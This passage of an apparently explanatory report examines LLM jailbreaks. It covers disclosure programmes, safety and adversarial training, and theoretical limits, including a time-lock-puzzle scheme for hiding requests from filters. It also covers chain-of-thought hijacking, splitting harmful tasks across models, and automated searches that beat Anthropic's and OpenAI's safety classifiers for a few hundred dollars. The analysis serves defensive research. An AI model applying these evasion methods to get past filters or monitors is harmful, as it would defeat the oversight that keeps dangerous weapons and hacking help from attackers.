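In May 2025, Anthropic expected that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on no more than 10 to 20% of days. In the model, this means a λτ of about 0.1 to 0.2. A new public jailbreak could then appear at most once every 45 to 95 days if repairs take ten days, or once every two to four weeks if they take three.

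The company's experience up to February 2026 fits the estimate but doesn't confirm it. If no public jailbreak appears in nine months, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about one every three months, by the same reasoning as the 3/n rule for clean tests. At that rate, at least one public jailbreak would be working 11% of the time if repairs took ten days, and 28% of the time if they took thirty. Slow repair of privately reported jailbreaks does no harm unless somebody else finds the same method, and the model can't show how often that happens.

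One published trick often inspires several more, so real jailbreaks tend to appear in clusters rather than independently at a steady rate. Because clustered jailbreaks overlap in time, the same number of them leaves a working jailbreak available for less of the time. Many also exploit the same weakness, so a single repair may stop several, including some the developer has never seen. But a repair that blocks only the reported wording may fail as soon as someone changes the wording, in which case τ is much longer than the developer thinks.

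In the model, every day of exposure is also equally harmful. Anthropic argues that brief exposure is tolerable because it expects a non-expert trying to make a biological weapon to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. The company admits it isn't sure of this. Someone might get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out without further help, in which case three days of exposure would be more than enough.

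### Why some reports lead nowhere

Developers can't begin to repair a jailbreak if the person who finds it has nowhere to send it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that, among the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic gave people a definite way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, but he got only an automated reply.

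Google prefers to collect reports of jailbreaks through its products, arguing that jailbreaks need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that a developer can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's experience supports both views, since some of its repairs take days and others take months. But whichever view is right, Google's reporting buttons are a poor way to collect jailbreaks, because they let users flag a bad answer without describing the method that produced it.

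Developers may also have legal reasons not to encourage reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a warning from legal scholars that a written record of a known risk could later help someone sue the company for negligence. The warning describes an incentive, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a particular report went unanswered because of it or because the safety team was understaffed.

Where a reporting programme exists, its confidentiality terms can prevent other companies from repairing the same weakness. Anthropic's bounty programme for jailbreaks related to biological and similar weapons forbids participants to discuss even repaired jailbreaks without the company's consent, and OpenAI's has similar terms. Some secrecy is necessary, because publishing a method before the weakness is repaired lets anyone use it. But many jailbreaks work on several companies' models, and the terms don't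 clearly allow a participant to warn the other companies. People who refuse to sign may publish their methods or keep them to themselves.

Software security has long used temporary embargoes, in which the finder of a flaw tells the affected companies, gives them a few months to fix it, and then publishes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to manage such embargoes for jailbreaks. It would grade reports, alert every affected developer and publish how long repairs take. University researchers took a step in this direction in July 2026 with FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, an organisation that has coordinated software repairs since 1988. FLARE-AI still depends on developers choosing to respond.

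Anthropic's newer programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. But it pays nothing, so it may attract fewer people willing to spend 50 hours looking for a jailbreak.

Developers and finders also disagree about what deserves an urgent repair. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak shortly after the model's launch and Anthropic denied that it was a real one. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers, and he and Barton-Cooper report that the companies listen but dispute severity and set their own timetables. Anthropic still repaired the Fable 5 bypass that Amazon researchers had reported, even though it considered the exposed behaviour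 routine defensive work.

To make such judgements more consistent, Anthropic and its partners have drafted a scale that rates the severity of hacking-related jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0 whatever its other scores. For example, one that helped someone find the software flaw Log4Shell would have been serious in December 2021 but would score 0 today, because every scanner now detects the flaw. The scale gives both sides specific criteria to argue about, but Anthropic still assigns the scores in its own reports.

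Some developers leave even public jailbreaks unrepaired. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, in May 2026. The model refused every direct harmful request. But a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked unchanged on every request and took about 15 minutes of effort. Two other attacks, which took about 45 and 150 minutes, each succeeded 99.6% of the time. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

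DeepSeek could have trained the new model to resist a prompt that was already public. It could also have blocked the prompt in its own service, where the researchers ran their tests. But it can't repair the copies that people have downloaded. A jailbreak that works on a fixed copy of a model keeps working indefinitely. If people find new jailbreaks independently at an average rate of λ per day, the chance that at least one exists after t days is 1 − e^(−λt). At an average of one new jailbreak a month, that chance reaches 95% after three months.

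## Can safety training close the gap?

Retraining a classifier fixes weaknesses that someone has already found. Developers hope safety training will do more, ideally producing a model that refuses harmful requests however they are disguised. Whether it can close the gap between jailbreakers' and developers' iteration budgets depends on what counts as closing it.

In the strictest sense, closing the gap means making jailbreaks impossible, so that no input gets a forbidden answer. A developer could settle for making them so hard to find that nobody with a realistic budget finds one, even though they still exist. Or it could make them unprofitable, so that finding one costs more than it is worth to the jailbreaker.

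If each jailbreak attempt costs c dollars and independently succeeds with probability p, finding one that works costs c/p on average. Safety training makes jailbreaks impossible only if it reduces p to zero, but it can make them unaffordable by raising c/p far above what attackers can spend, or unprofitable by raising it above the value of the answer. At one cent per attempt and a 1 in 100 chance of success, the average cost is $1, which deters hardly anyone. If training cuts the chance to one in a million, the average cost rises to $10,000. That is too much for someone who wants help writing spam, but not for a gang expecting a $1 million ransom.

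### What refusal training changes

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection, and picks up whatever it contains about weapons and crime. Safety training comes afterwards. In the simplest method, developers pair harmful requests with suitable refusals and adjust the model's parameters to make those refusals more likely. They usually continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers, a scoring system based on human judgements or written rules grades them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Developers also include harmless requests so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

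Safety training makes a harmful answer less likely but may leave the model able to write one. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier findings of this kind. Lee and colleagues found that a common training method taught a model to avoid toxic text without removing what the model had learned about such text. Qi and colleagues argued that safety training often changes mainly the first few tokens of a reply. If so, an attack mostly needs to get the model past its opening words, which would explain why GCG and similar searches aim for a reply that begins by agreeing.

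### Training against attacks

Adversarial training adds attacks to the training examples. In its standard form, the developer looks for the parameters θ that solve

min over θ of the average, over harmful requests x, of [ max over a in A of L(θ, a(x)) ]

Here a(x) is the request x after an attack a has disguised it, A is the set of attacks the developer can search, and L is a loss that is high when the model complies. Training alternates between an inner step, which finds the attack that works best on the current model, and an outer step, which adjusts the model to refuse it.

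Training on a fixed set of attacks replaces the inner search with a list collected earlier. After a few passes the model refuses everything on the list, the loss falls almost to zero, and learning stops. The model may have learned a shortcut, such as refusing any prompt with odd capital letters. A search inside the training loop would expose the shortcut, because it would move on to attacks with normal capitals and the loss would rise again. StruQ and MetaSecAlign, two of the training-based defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, were trained on fixed examples.

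Searching for attacks during training helps only with attacks that the search can reach, and attackers can look outside the set A that the developer chose. Training R2D2 against freshly generated GCG strings didn't protect it from the different kind of prompt that Andriushchenko and colleagues used.

The loop also needs more searches for each successful attack as the training takes effect. If the attacker is a copy of the developer's own model without the safety training, Panfilov and colleagues' trend implies success on about 31% of requests, so collecting 1,000 successful attacks would take about 3,200 short searches. If training cuts the success rate to one request in 10,000, the next 1,000 will take ten million searches. Outsiders' searches become harder too, but an outsider needs only one success, while the developer needs thousands. However, the developer has to do this work only once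 to protect every user of the model.

Automation makes it much easier for developers to find attacks to train against than when people wrote them by hand. This is one of the better reasons for optimism that training can put jailbreaks out of practical reach. It doesn't help make them impossible, since a search that finds nothing only puts an upper limit on p, the chance that an attempt succeeds.

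### Can a long enough prompt always succeed?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that, under certain assumptions, training that makes a behaviour rare without removing it can't make jailbreaks impossible. They treat the model as a mixture of an ill-behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved one P₊:

P = α·P₋ + (1 − α)·P₊

The weight α is the share of the ill-behaved component before anyone has typed a prompt. Good safety training makes it tiny. But a prompt changes the weights, because the model continues a text in the manner of whichever component was more likely to have produced it. Suppose the attacker writes sentences typical of P₋. If each sentence favours P₋ over P₊ by at least β on average, measured in natural logarithms, then after n sentences

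log-odds of the ill-behaved component ≈ log(α/(1 − α)) + nβ

The two components are about even when n reaches log(1/α)/β, and after that the ill-behaved one quickly takes over. Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and assume that P₋ averages no better than some negative score γ. They prove that a prompt of

(1/β)·(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences is enough to bring the whole model's average score below γ + ε, for any small ε.

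Lowering α helps developers little, because the number of sentences an attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. With ε = 0.1, β = 5 and α at one in a billion, about five sentences are enough. If better training makes the ill-behaved component a million times rarer still, the attacker needs about three more. The starting values of α and β are within the ranges Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models, where β was between 5 and 20 and α was between one in 70 million and one in ten trillion.

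They also tried the method on Llama 2 13B chat. They couldn't extract the model's real ill-behaved component, so they fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable and prompted the original model with sentences from the copy. The original model became disagreeable after roughly three sentences, close to what their fitted values implied. A default prompt telling the model to behave well delayed this by about one sentence.

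Related theorems cover some obvious countermeasures. If the developer puts protective instructions ahead of the user's text, the prompt length that guarantees the attacker success grows in proportion to the length of those instructions. In a conversation, the model's own refusals become part of the text and push it back towards good behaviour, so the attacker has to write more. The developer can also generate n answers and send only the best one, which adds log(n)/β sentences to the length the attacker needs. With β = 5, generating 1,000 answers to every request would add fewer than one and a half sentences.

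This argument depends on the mixture describing the model fairly well. The ill-behaved component, P₋, has to stay ill-behaved after every prompt, and each further sentence has to keep distinguishing it from the other component, though the proof tolerates a slow decline. Safety training could break the first condition by teaching the model to refuse in the very contexts that P₋ would produce. The theory also scores single sentences, and its experiments concern attitudes such as agreeableness, which are very different from the ability to answer fifty chemistry questions correctly.

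Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could in theory protect a very well-trained model, because the attack wouldn't fit. But such a limit offers little protection when an attack takes only five or eight sentences. Their formula also gives a length that is sufficient for an attack but not necessary, so a developer can't conclude that shorter prompts will fail.

Safety training may help the attacker in one respect. The estimated β was about five times smaller for a model without safety training than for the chat model. From this, Wolf and colleagues conjecture that training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

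Developers could make α zero by never teaching the model the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) tested this by filtering texts about dangerous biology out of the training data before training models from scratch. The models resisted a good deal of later retraining, but could still use the missing information when someone put it in the prompt. Filtering comes closer to making certain jailbreaks impossible than refusal training does. It suits narrow subjects but would be a poor way to stop hacking, because a model that has never read about software flaws can't help fix them.

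### Instructions that a filter can't find

Ball and colleagues study filters that sit outside the model. Their result matters for safety training because they conclude from it that a developer can't leave an untrusted model as it is and rely on a separate program to judge its inputs and outputs. The main proof describes an attack in three steps:

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful request with a key that is the answer to a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that takes a known amount of time and that extra processors can't speed up.
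2. The attacker takes a simple program that writes innocent prompts by choosing each word partly at random, and replaces its random numbers with the puzzle and the encrypted request. Both look random, so the resulting prompt looks like any other innocent one.
3. The main model works back from the words to the numbers, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. A filter that has much less computing time can't solve the puzzle, so it can't tell the prompt from a harmless one.

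The puzzle is to calculate r^(2^t) mod n, the remainder after dividing by n, where n is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who doesn't know the primes has to square r, take the remainder, and repeat this t times. With n = 5 × 11 = 55, r = 2 and t = 10, ten squarings give 16. The person who chose 5 and 11 can take a shortcut, because subtracting multiples of (5 − 1)(11 − 1) = 40 from the exponent doesn't change the result. They can reduce the exponent from 2^10 = 1,024 to 24 and calculate 2^24 mod 55 = 16 directly. When n has several hundred digits and t is a billion, the attacker, who knows the primes, needs a few thousand multiplications, while everyone else needs a billion.

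The proof requires that such puzzles exist, that the filter runs much faster than the model, and that the filter must let through many different innocent prompts. The second condition is realistic, because a filter as expensive as the main model would roughly double the cost of the service. But the third step of the attack needs a model with a built-in procedure for finding and solving hidden puzzles. Ball and colleagues construct such a model and acknowledge that its behaviour is contrived, but they argue that theoretical weaknesses often become practical. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through an Ethereum contract flaw that people had regarded as an oddity.

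Further theorems cover filters with much more computing time, if the model cooperates with the attacker through a secret or public key. Another theorem covers filters that read the model's answers, but only when the harm itself is hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of client. They note that an output filter is trivial to build when the harm is easy to recognise.

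The result is a serious warning for anyone who has to use a model from a developer they don't trust. If the model contained such a mechanism, the attack would be possible and take little effort, so the filter would not close the gap in any of the three senses. A developer filtering its own model is in a better position, since nobody has shown that ordinary training produces this mechanism. The proof also places no limit on safety training.

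### Do the assumptions still hold after 2026?

AI systems solved several problems in late 2026 that experts had expected to stay hard, and Ball and colleagues' proofs depend on certain problems being hard. (Wolf and colleagues' proof uses only probability, so these results don't affect it.)

In October, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a basic problem about whether a logical formula can be true, needs exponential time. Ball and colleagues don't assume the hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that OpenAI's new algorithm applies only to a particular family of logic problems, not to everything researchers consider similarly hard. The algorithm doesn't threaten the secret primes either, because the best existing methods for factoring large numbers are already far faster than turning factoring into a logic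 problem and running the algorithm on it.

The results on lattices are more relevant. Ball and colleagues mention that designers can also build time-lock puzzles from learning with errors (LWE), a problem about recovering hidden numbers from noisy equations, which people had expected to resist even quantum computers. On November 30, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that undermines versions of the problem with extra algebraic structure. In theory these versions are no longer hard for quantum computers, and Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, expects cryptographers to fall back on generic LWE, which lacks that structure. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that the attack is wildly impractical, needing more than 2^1000 operations against even the weakest standard settings. The reviewing cryptographers found no quantum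 improvement against less structured lattices and no new attack for ordinary computers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, records that Anthropic's three companion papers raised the company's confidence in unstructured lattices.

Two days later, US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, the accompanying guidance still accepted 3,072-bit RSA, which relies on the same kind of secret primes as the puzzle, as a stopgap for systems that can't yet upgrade. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) infers from this that AI has made no progress on factoring. That seems reasonable, but the puzzle depends on slightly more than factoring being hard. There must also be no quick way to get the answer without the primes, and advice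 about RSA doesn't settle whether there is one.

The assumptions appear to hold as of early December 2026, though with less certainty than a year earlier. A large quantum computer would break the version with secret primes, but nobody has one. The theorem about secret keys is the most secure, because a model and an attacker who share a long enough secret can hide one harmful prompt without relying on any problem being hard to solve. Breaking the puzzles would only remove an argument against filters, not show that any actual filter works.

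### Why existence says little about cost

Suppose an attack adds 20 tokens to a request, and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, so there are 10^100 possible additions. On one model, one addition in 10,000 works, while on another only a single addition works. A jailbreak exists for both models, but at a cent a try, a random search would cost on average about $100 on the first and far more than all the money in the world on the second.

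Feedback can make an attack far cheaper. If the second model's replies revealed whether each token was right, the attacker could find the tokens one position at a time. That would take at most 20 × 100,000 tries, or two million, and cost at most $20,000. A theorem that proves only that working inputs exist can't distinguish these cases, because the cost depends on how common those inputs are and how much the attacker learns from a failed try.

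Wolf and colleagues prove that the prompt exists and describe how to build it from sentences drawn from the model's ill-behaved component. They could do this for Llama 2 because they had its weights and could fine-tune a copy. Someone attacking a closed model would need a stand-in, such as an open-weight model that behaves badly in the same way. This is easy for disagreeable opinions, and anyone could write the sentences by hand. For a nerve agent, a faithful sample from a component that gives out the instructions would already contain much of what the attacker wanted. The difficulty of the attack therefore depends on whether examples of milder rule-breaking would work just as well, which the theorem does not establish.

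### What happens when both sides spend more

In image recognition, larger models and more training data have improved resistance to attack without solving the problem. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe and colleagues looked for the same trends in language models. They mostly used classification tasks, such as spam detection, where success is easy to judge but the setting differs from a chatbot's.

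Without safety training, larger models weren't consistently harder to attack. With adversarial training, larger models learned from fewer examples but needed more compute overall, because each example took much more compute. Attackers who used more compute did steadily better against models with and without adversarial training. For every model in the study, when the developer doubled its adversarial training compute, the attacker needed less than twice as much compute to keep the same success rate.

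Suppose the attacker's cost grows as D^s, where D is the compute the developer puts into adversarial training and s is below 1. If s were 0.5, to take an invented example, the developer would need 100 times as much compute to make attacks ten times as expensive. The developer would lose this race if both sides had equal resources, but they don't, and a company that can raise D by a factor of 10,000 still makes attacks 100 times as expensive. That could put jailbreaks out of reach for someone with $100 and make them unprofitable for many others, though they would still be possible. Howe and colleagues think that larger models with adversarial training may eventually give the defence the advantage.

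*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) converts attackers' queries into a common measure of compute, so that it can compare attacks that use very different numbers of tries. In tests on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, greater size helped more against some attacks than others. Taken with earlier studies, the results suggest that size alone doesn't reliably protect a model and that extra attack compute predictably helps the attacker.

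None of this tests whether a sufficiently intelligent model would recognise a trick, but *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's work, offers some evidence. It compared models' resistance in a public attack competition with their scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. More capable models tended to resist slightly better, but the R² was 0.097, meaning that a straight-line fit based on GPQA scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance.

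This is compatible with the much stronger effect of capability that Panfilov and colleagues found, because they held the attacker fixed and tested targets across a wide range of ability, including some very weak ones. In the competition, people could choose their own methods, and the organisers had little reason to include weak models. A narrow range of ability tends to lower R², so the figure may not apply to all models. But among models that companies might release, a high exam score does little to predict how well a model will resist jailbreaks.

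Davies attributes the improvements to deliberate investment instead. His measure of difficulty, which he calls rough, is how long his team took to find a universal jailbreak, here meaning a method that consistently gets accurate harmful answers over many exchanges.

| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | About 10 minutes, with a public attack | More than 7 hours |
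| One model, different subjects | About 10 minutes for other harmful requests | About 5 hours for biological misuse |
| Latest models from different developers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The second row is the most telling because it concerns a single model, so general capability can't explain the thirtyfold difference between subjects. The developer had put its effort into biology. UKTN (2025) reports the same pattern in the institute's published findings, where the time needed rose roughly 40-fold but every system was still vulnerable.

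Safety training can't be credited with all of the improvement, because the investment Davies describes also includes separate classifiers, and he doesn't say how much each contributed. But the figures show that money and attention can make models harder to jailbreak. FAR.AI reached a similar conclusion after finding that the cost of attack ranged from $58 to more than $14,000 across the models it tested. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* notes that every weakness belonged to a known class and that other companies' products already defend against each one.

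Seven hours of work still costs only about $3,600 at the $520 an hour that Anthropic once used to set its bounty. That is unprofitable for a prankster but affordable for a criminal group. Most people would take longer, since Davies' team has done this work for two years. Davies expects attacks to grow more sophisticated as defences improve, and says of a lasting solution that "we're a long way from cracking it".

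### Does longer reasoning help?

A model that reasons before it replies can work out the intent behind a disguised request. In *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI researchers taught models the text of the company's safety policies and trained them to reason about which rule applied before answering. The models became harder to jailbreak and also refused fewer harmless requests, an unusual combination and a good argument for this kind of training. A model that has learned the reason for a rule may apply it to an attack that looks like nothing in its training data, which a model that had only learned a list of suspicious phrases would miss.

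In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (January 2025), Zaremba and colleagues, also at OpenAI, tested the effect of reasoning time alone. They let two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, think for longer about each request, without any adversarial training for the tasks. The success rate of many kinds of attack fell towards zero as the models used more compute. On some requests for harmful help, though, more thinking didn't stop the attacks, perhaps because the attacker had found a wording that the policy arguably allowed. The researchers also found attacks on the reasoning itself, which made a model think less or reason unproductively.

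Longer reasoning raises c, the cost of each try, because the service has to produce more tokens and usually bills for them. It also lowers p, the chance that a try works. If a try becomes ten times as expensive and a tenth as likely to succeed, the average search costs 100 times as much. But the developer or its customers also pay for the extra reasoning on harmless requests, a running cost that adversarial training doesn't have.

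Follow-up studies have been less encouraging. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu et al., 2025) found similar benefits in open-weight models, but only when the attacker couldn't read the reasoning. When the reasoning was visible, longer reasoning made the models less safe because there were more places for harmful content to appear. Hiding the reasoning helps a company that runs its own service, but not one that releases its weights.

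*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that exploits long reasoning by giving the model a lengthy harmless problem to work through before the harmful request. The attack succeeded on 94% of HarmBench requests against Claude 4 Sonnet. Hagendorff and colleagues' autonomous attackers had obtained the most harmful grade of answer from the same model on fewer than 3% of requests. The two studies used different requests and standards of success, but these can't plausibly explain the whole difference. A model whose reasoning helps it resist one family of attacks can still be highly vulnerable to another.

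There is less evidence for the current generation of models. The low success rates that Franco measured on recent Claude models suggest that training has improved a great deal since these experiments, but they don't show how much reasoning contributed. Reasoning is probably among the most useful tools for making attackers work harder, though nothing in these results suggests that it makes jailbreaks impossible.

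### Requests that training can't sort

A developer could make jailbreaks impossible by training its model to refuse every request. Doing so while keeping the model useful is difficult, and the limits have little to do with how clever the training is.

Suppose 10,000 people ask the same question about how a toxin affects the nerves, and one of them intends to poison somebody. Answering helps the poisoner, but refusing turns away 9,999 students, nurses and novelists. No amount of training or reasoning lets the model refuse only the poisoner, because the requests are identical and don't reveal intent. Even if the model followed its rules perfectly, the developer would still have to decide how many needless refusals to accept to stop one harmful use.

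Hacking raises this problem constantly. Anthropic wants security staff to use Claude Fable 5 to find flaws in their own software, but an attacker planning a break-in would ask for the same help. The company therefore doesn't try to block everything related to hacking. If the model's rules allow the answer, someone who gets it under a false pretext may not have jailbroken the model.

An attacker can exploit this by splitting a harmful project into innocent parts. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) gave the difficult but harmless parts of a task to a strong, well-protected model and the easy but harmful parts to a weak one that would comply. Together the models did tasks such as writing code for an attack much better than either did alone. The strong model received only harmless requests, so improving its refusals would have made no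 difference unless it had started refusing ordinary programming questions.

To split a task, someone has to know which parts the project needs, phrase each one so that it looks harmless, notice mistakes and combine the answers. People with no training in biology would struggle to do this for a biological weapon, and they are the people whom safeguards against biological misuse mainly aim to stop. An expert would find it easier but also needs less help from the model. A weaker model can do some of the planning, as it did in Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt's experiments, so the difficulty of splitting tasks will probably protect the public less as freely available models improve.

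## Do classifiers and account monitoring change the balance?

In Anthropic's tests, safeguard classifiers stopped far more attacks than safety training did. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, took a sample of prompts that people had used to attack one of the company's systems and ran them against different versions of it. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to 16% of the prompts, and one with safety training to 14%. Adding a classifier on the user's input cut the figure to 2%, and adding another on the model's output cut it to 0.5%. (The first figure is low for an unprotected model, probably because many attackers had watered down their questions to get past the classifiers.)

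### How Anthropic trains the classifiers

Anthropic bases its classifiers on plain-language rules, which it calls a constitution. A model without safety training writes requests covering everything the rules allow or forbid, along with harmless and harmful answers. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model generates new attacks from descriptions of old ones. Anthropic adds harmless requests from contractors so that the classifiers learn what ordinary questions look like. If a new danger emerges, the company can edit the rules and generate new examples without waiting for an attack.

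The input classifier checks a prompt before the model answers. The output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it, because chatbots show their answers word by word and can't retract words the user has already seen. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer as soon as the estimate passes a threshold. A bug in an early version let attackers receive up to 128 more tokens after that point. One attacker seemed to have found a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced the success to the bug.

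Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers, more training examples and more kinds of rewriting all improved detection. A developer with plenty of computing power can therefore use it to build better classifiers.

### Two tests with human attackers

In early 2025, Anthropic published the results of two tests in which people looked for a universal jailbreak. The first was a two-month bounty on a prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively participated, and offered up to $15,000 for a method that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours, but this figure is uncertain, and Anthropic cites it as more than 3,000.

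No participant got answers to all ten questions, even though an answer needed only half the detail of an unguarded model's. When answers had to match the unguarded model's detail, no participant got more than six, counting every method they submitted. The best entries mostly exploited the grading, for example by eliciting very long answers that accumulated points. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product.

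An attacker who gets six of the ten detailed answers needed to build a weapon may be much less than 60% of the way to building it. If the attacker has a 60% chance of getting each answer, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This simplifies a model that Sharma and colleagues use, and it assumes that the chances are independent and that the attacker can't fill the gaps from other sources.

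The second test, which Anthropic's announcement of the method describes, was a public demonstration from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Its 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. For five days, nobody got through all eight questions, but four participants did in the last two days and shared $55,000. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline, because the attacker had to supply parts of one answer.

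The 3,700 hours are the total for all participants, so they don't show how long the winners worked. All four successes came at the end, and a longer test would probably have produced more. The test was also easier than a real attack, because an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while someone making a weapon would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, and on a real service it could have investigated people who repeatedly triggered them.

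Anthropic had also built a version of the classifiers that was practical to run. It used 23.7% more compute than the model alone and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000. That increase was not statistically significant. On 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, this version cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, although the test was static, so the attacks did not adapt to the classifiers.

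### A cheaper successor

The original system judged inputs and outputs separately. If an attacker got the model to answer in a kind of code, the answer could look harmless to a classifier that hadn't seen the question. In January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++* described a replacement that Anthropic had developed in stages. In the table, a weakness is serious if one attack answered more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

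| System | Extra compute (original = 100) | Serious weaknesses | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both sides | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, better one if needed | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, classifier if needed | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

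A classifier that read the answer alongside the question made attacks harder but took 50% more compute. Anthropic therefore added a first classifier that used less compute and passed only about 10% of exchanges to the better one. In the final version, a probe does the first check. A probe is a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model already calculates as it writes, so it adds almost no compute. On a model with 27 billion parameters, it would take about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe sends 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system then combines their scores. Anthropic puts the extra compute at about 1%.

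The probe and the separate classifier also tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more than two ordinary classifiers do. This reduces correlated failures, which weaken many stacks of safeguards.

Stopping an answer midway makes training difficult. Two answers may share a first sentence even though only one turns harmful, and a classifier trained to give the final verdict at every token would learn to score that sentence at 50%. The probe's training avoids this by weighting the error at token t by

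w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ_s exp(z_s/τ)

Here z_t is the probe's suspicion score at that token, averaged over the last few tokens. The sum runs over all the tokens s in the exchange, and τ is a constant. Tokens with low scores hardly count, so the probe can treat the shared opening as harmless without a penalty. A high score anywhere in a harmless answer counts heavily, which makes sense when a single alarm ends the answer.

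Anthropic says needless refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% in early 2025 to 0.05%. In the table, which gives a fairer comparison, the original design's rate was already down to 0.073% by then, and the two intermediate versions had lower rates than the final one.

The evidence on robustness rests on small counts. At the original system's rate, red-teamers would expect to find between three and four serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, but they would still have about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Combining the three newer systems, which all read both sides, gives stronger evidence. Red-teamers found eight serious weaknesses in 993,000 attempts on these systems, compared with about 19 expected at the original rate. Reading both sides therefore probably helps, but the counts are too small to rank the newer systems.

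Participants spent about 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak. One may still exist, since experts outside the bounty, using automated tools and a lot of effort, found universal jailbreaks for the version that runs a low-compute classifier first.

Getting past a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. Two attacks of the kind that beat the original system cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%. The gap between the two suggests that attackers could find other methods that reduce accuracy less.

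### An automated search for $330

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published an automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking. Its only feedback from each query is whether the classifier blocked it. The attack works up from easy targets to hard ones, keeping the changes that help. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, 2026) used it against the classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5, then tested the results on new questions about biological misuse.

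| | Anthropic's classifiers | GPT-5's input classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the search | About $330 | About $210 |
| Queries | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Average score | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Average score with extra prompting | 68% | Not reported |
| Best of 50 tries per question | 39.9% | 94.3% |
| Best of 50 with extra prompting | 80.4% | Not reported |

The score measures how many specific technical details an answer contained, and it was 0% on both systems without the attack. The averages leave out empty responses, so they overstate what a typical attempt would get. The two systems also faced different questions, so the table can't show which company's classifier was weaker.

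Each query against Anthropic's classifiers cost about a twentieth of a cent, so $100 would buy about 200,000 tries. But an attacker also needs an efficient way to search. On a simple test classifier, random search never succeeded, while the new method finished in 25,000 to 30,000 queries because it learned more from each one. A search on a single question also produced text that worked on many others, so the attacker needn't pay for a new search each time. Anthropic confirmed that the result would have met its bounty programme's standard for a universal jailbreak.

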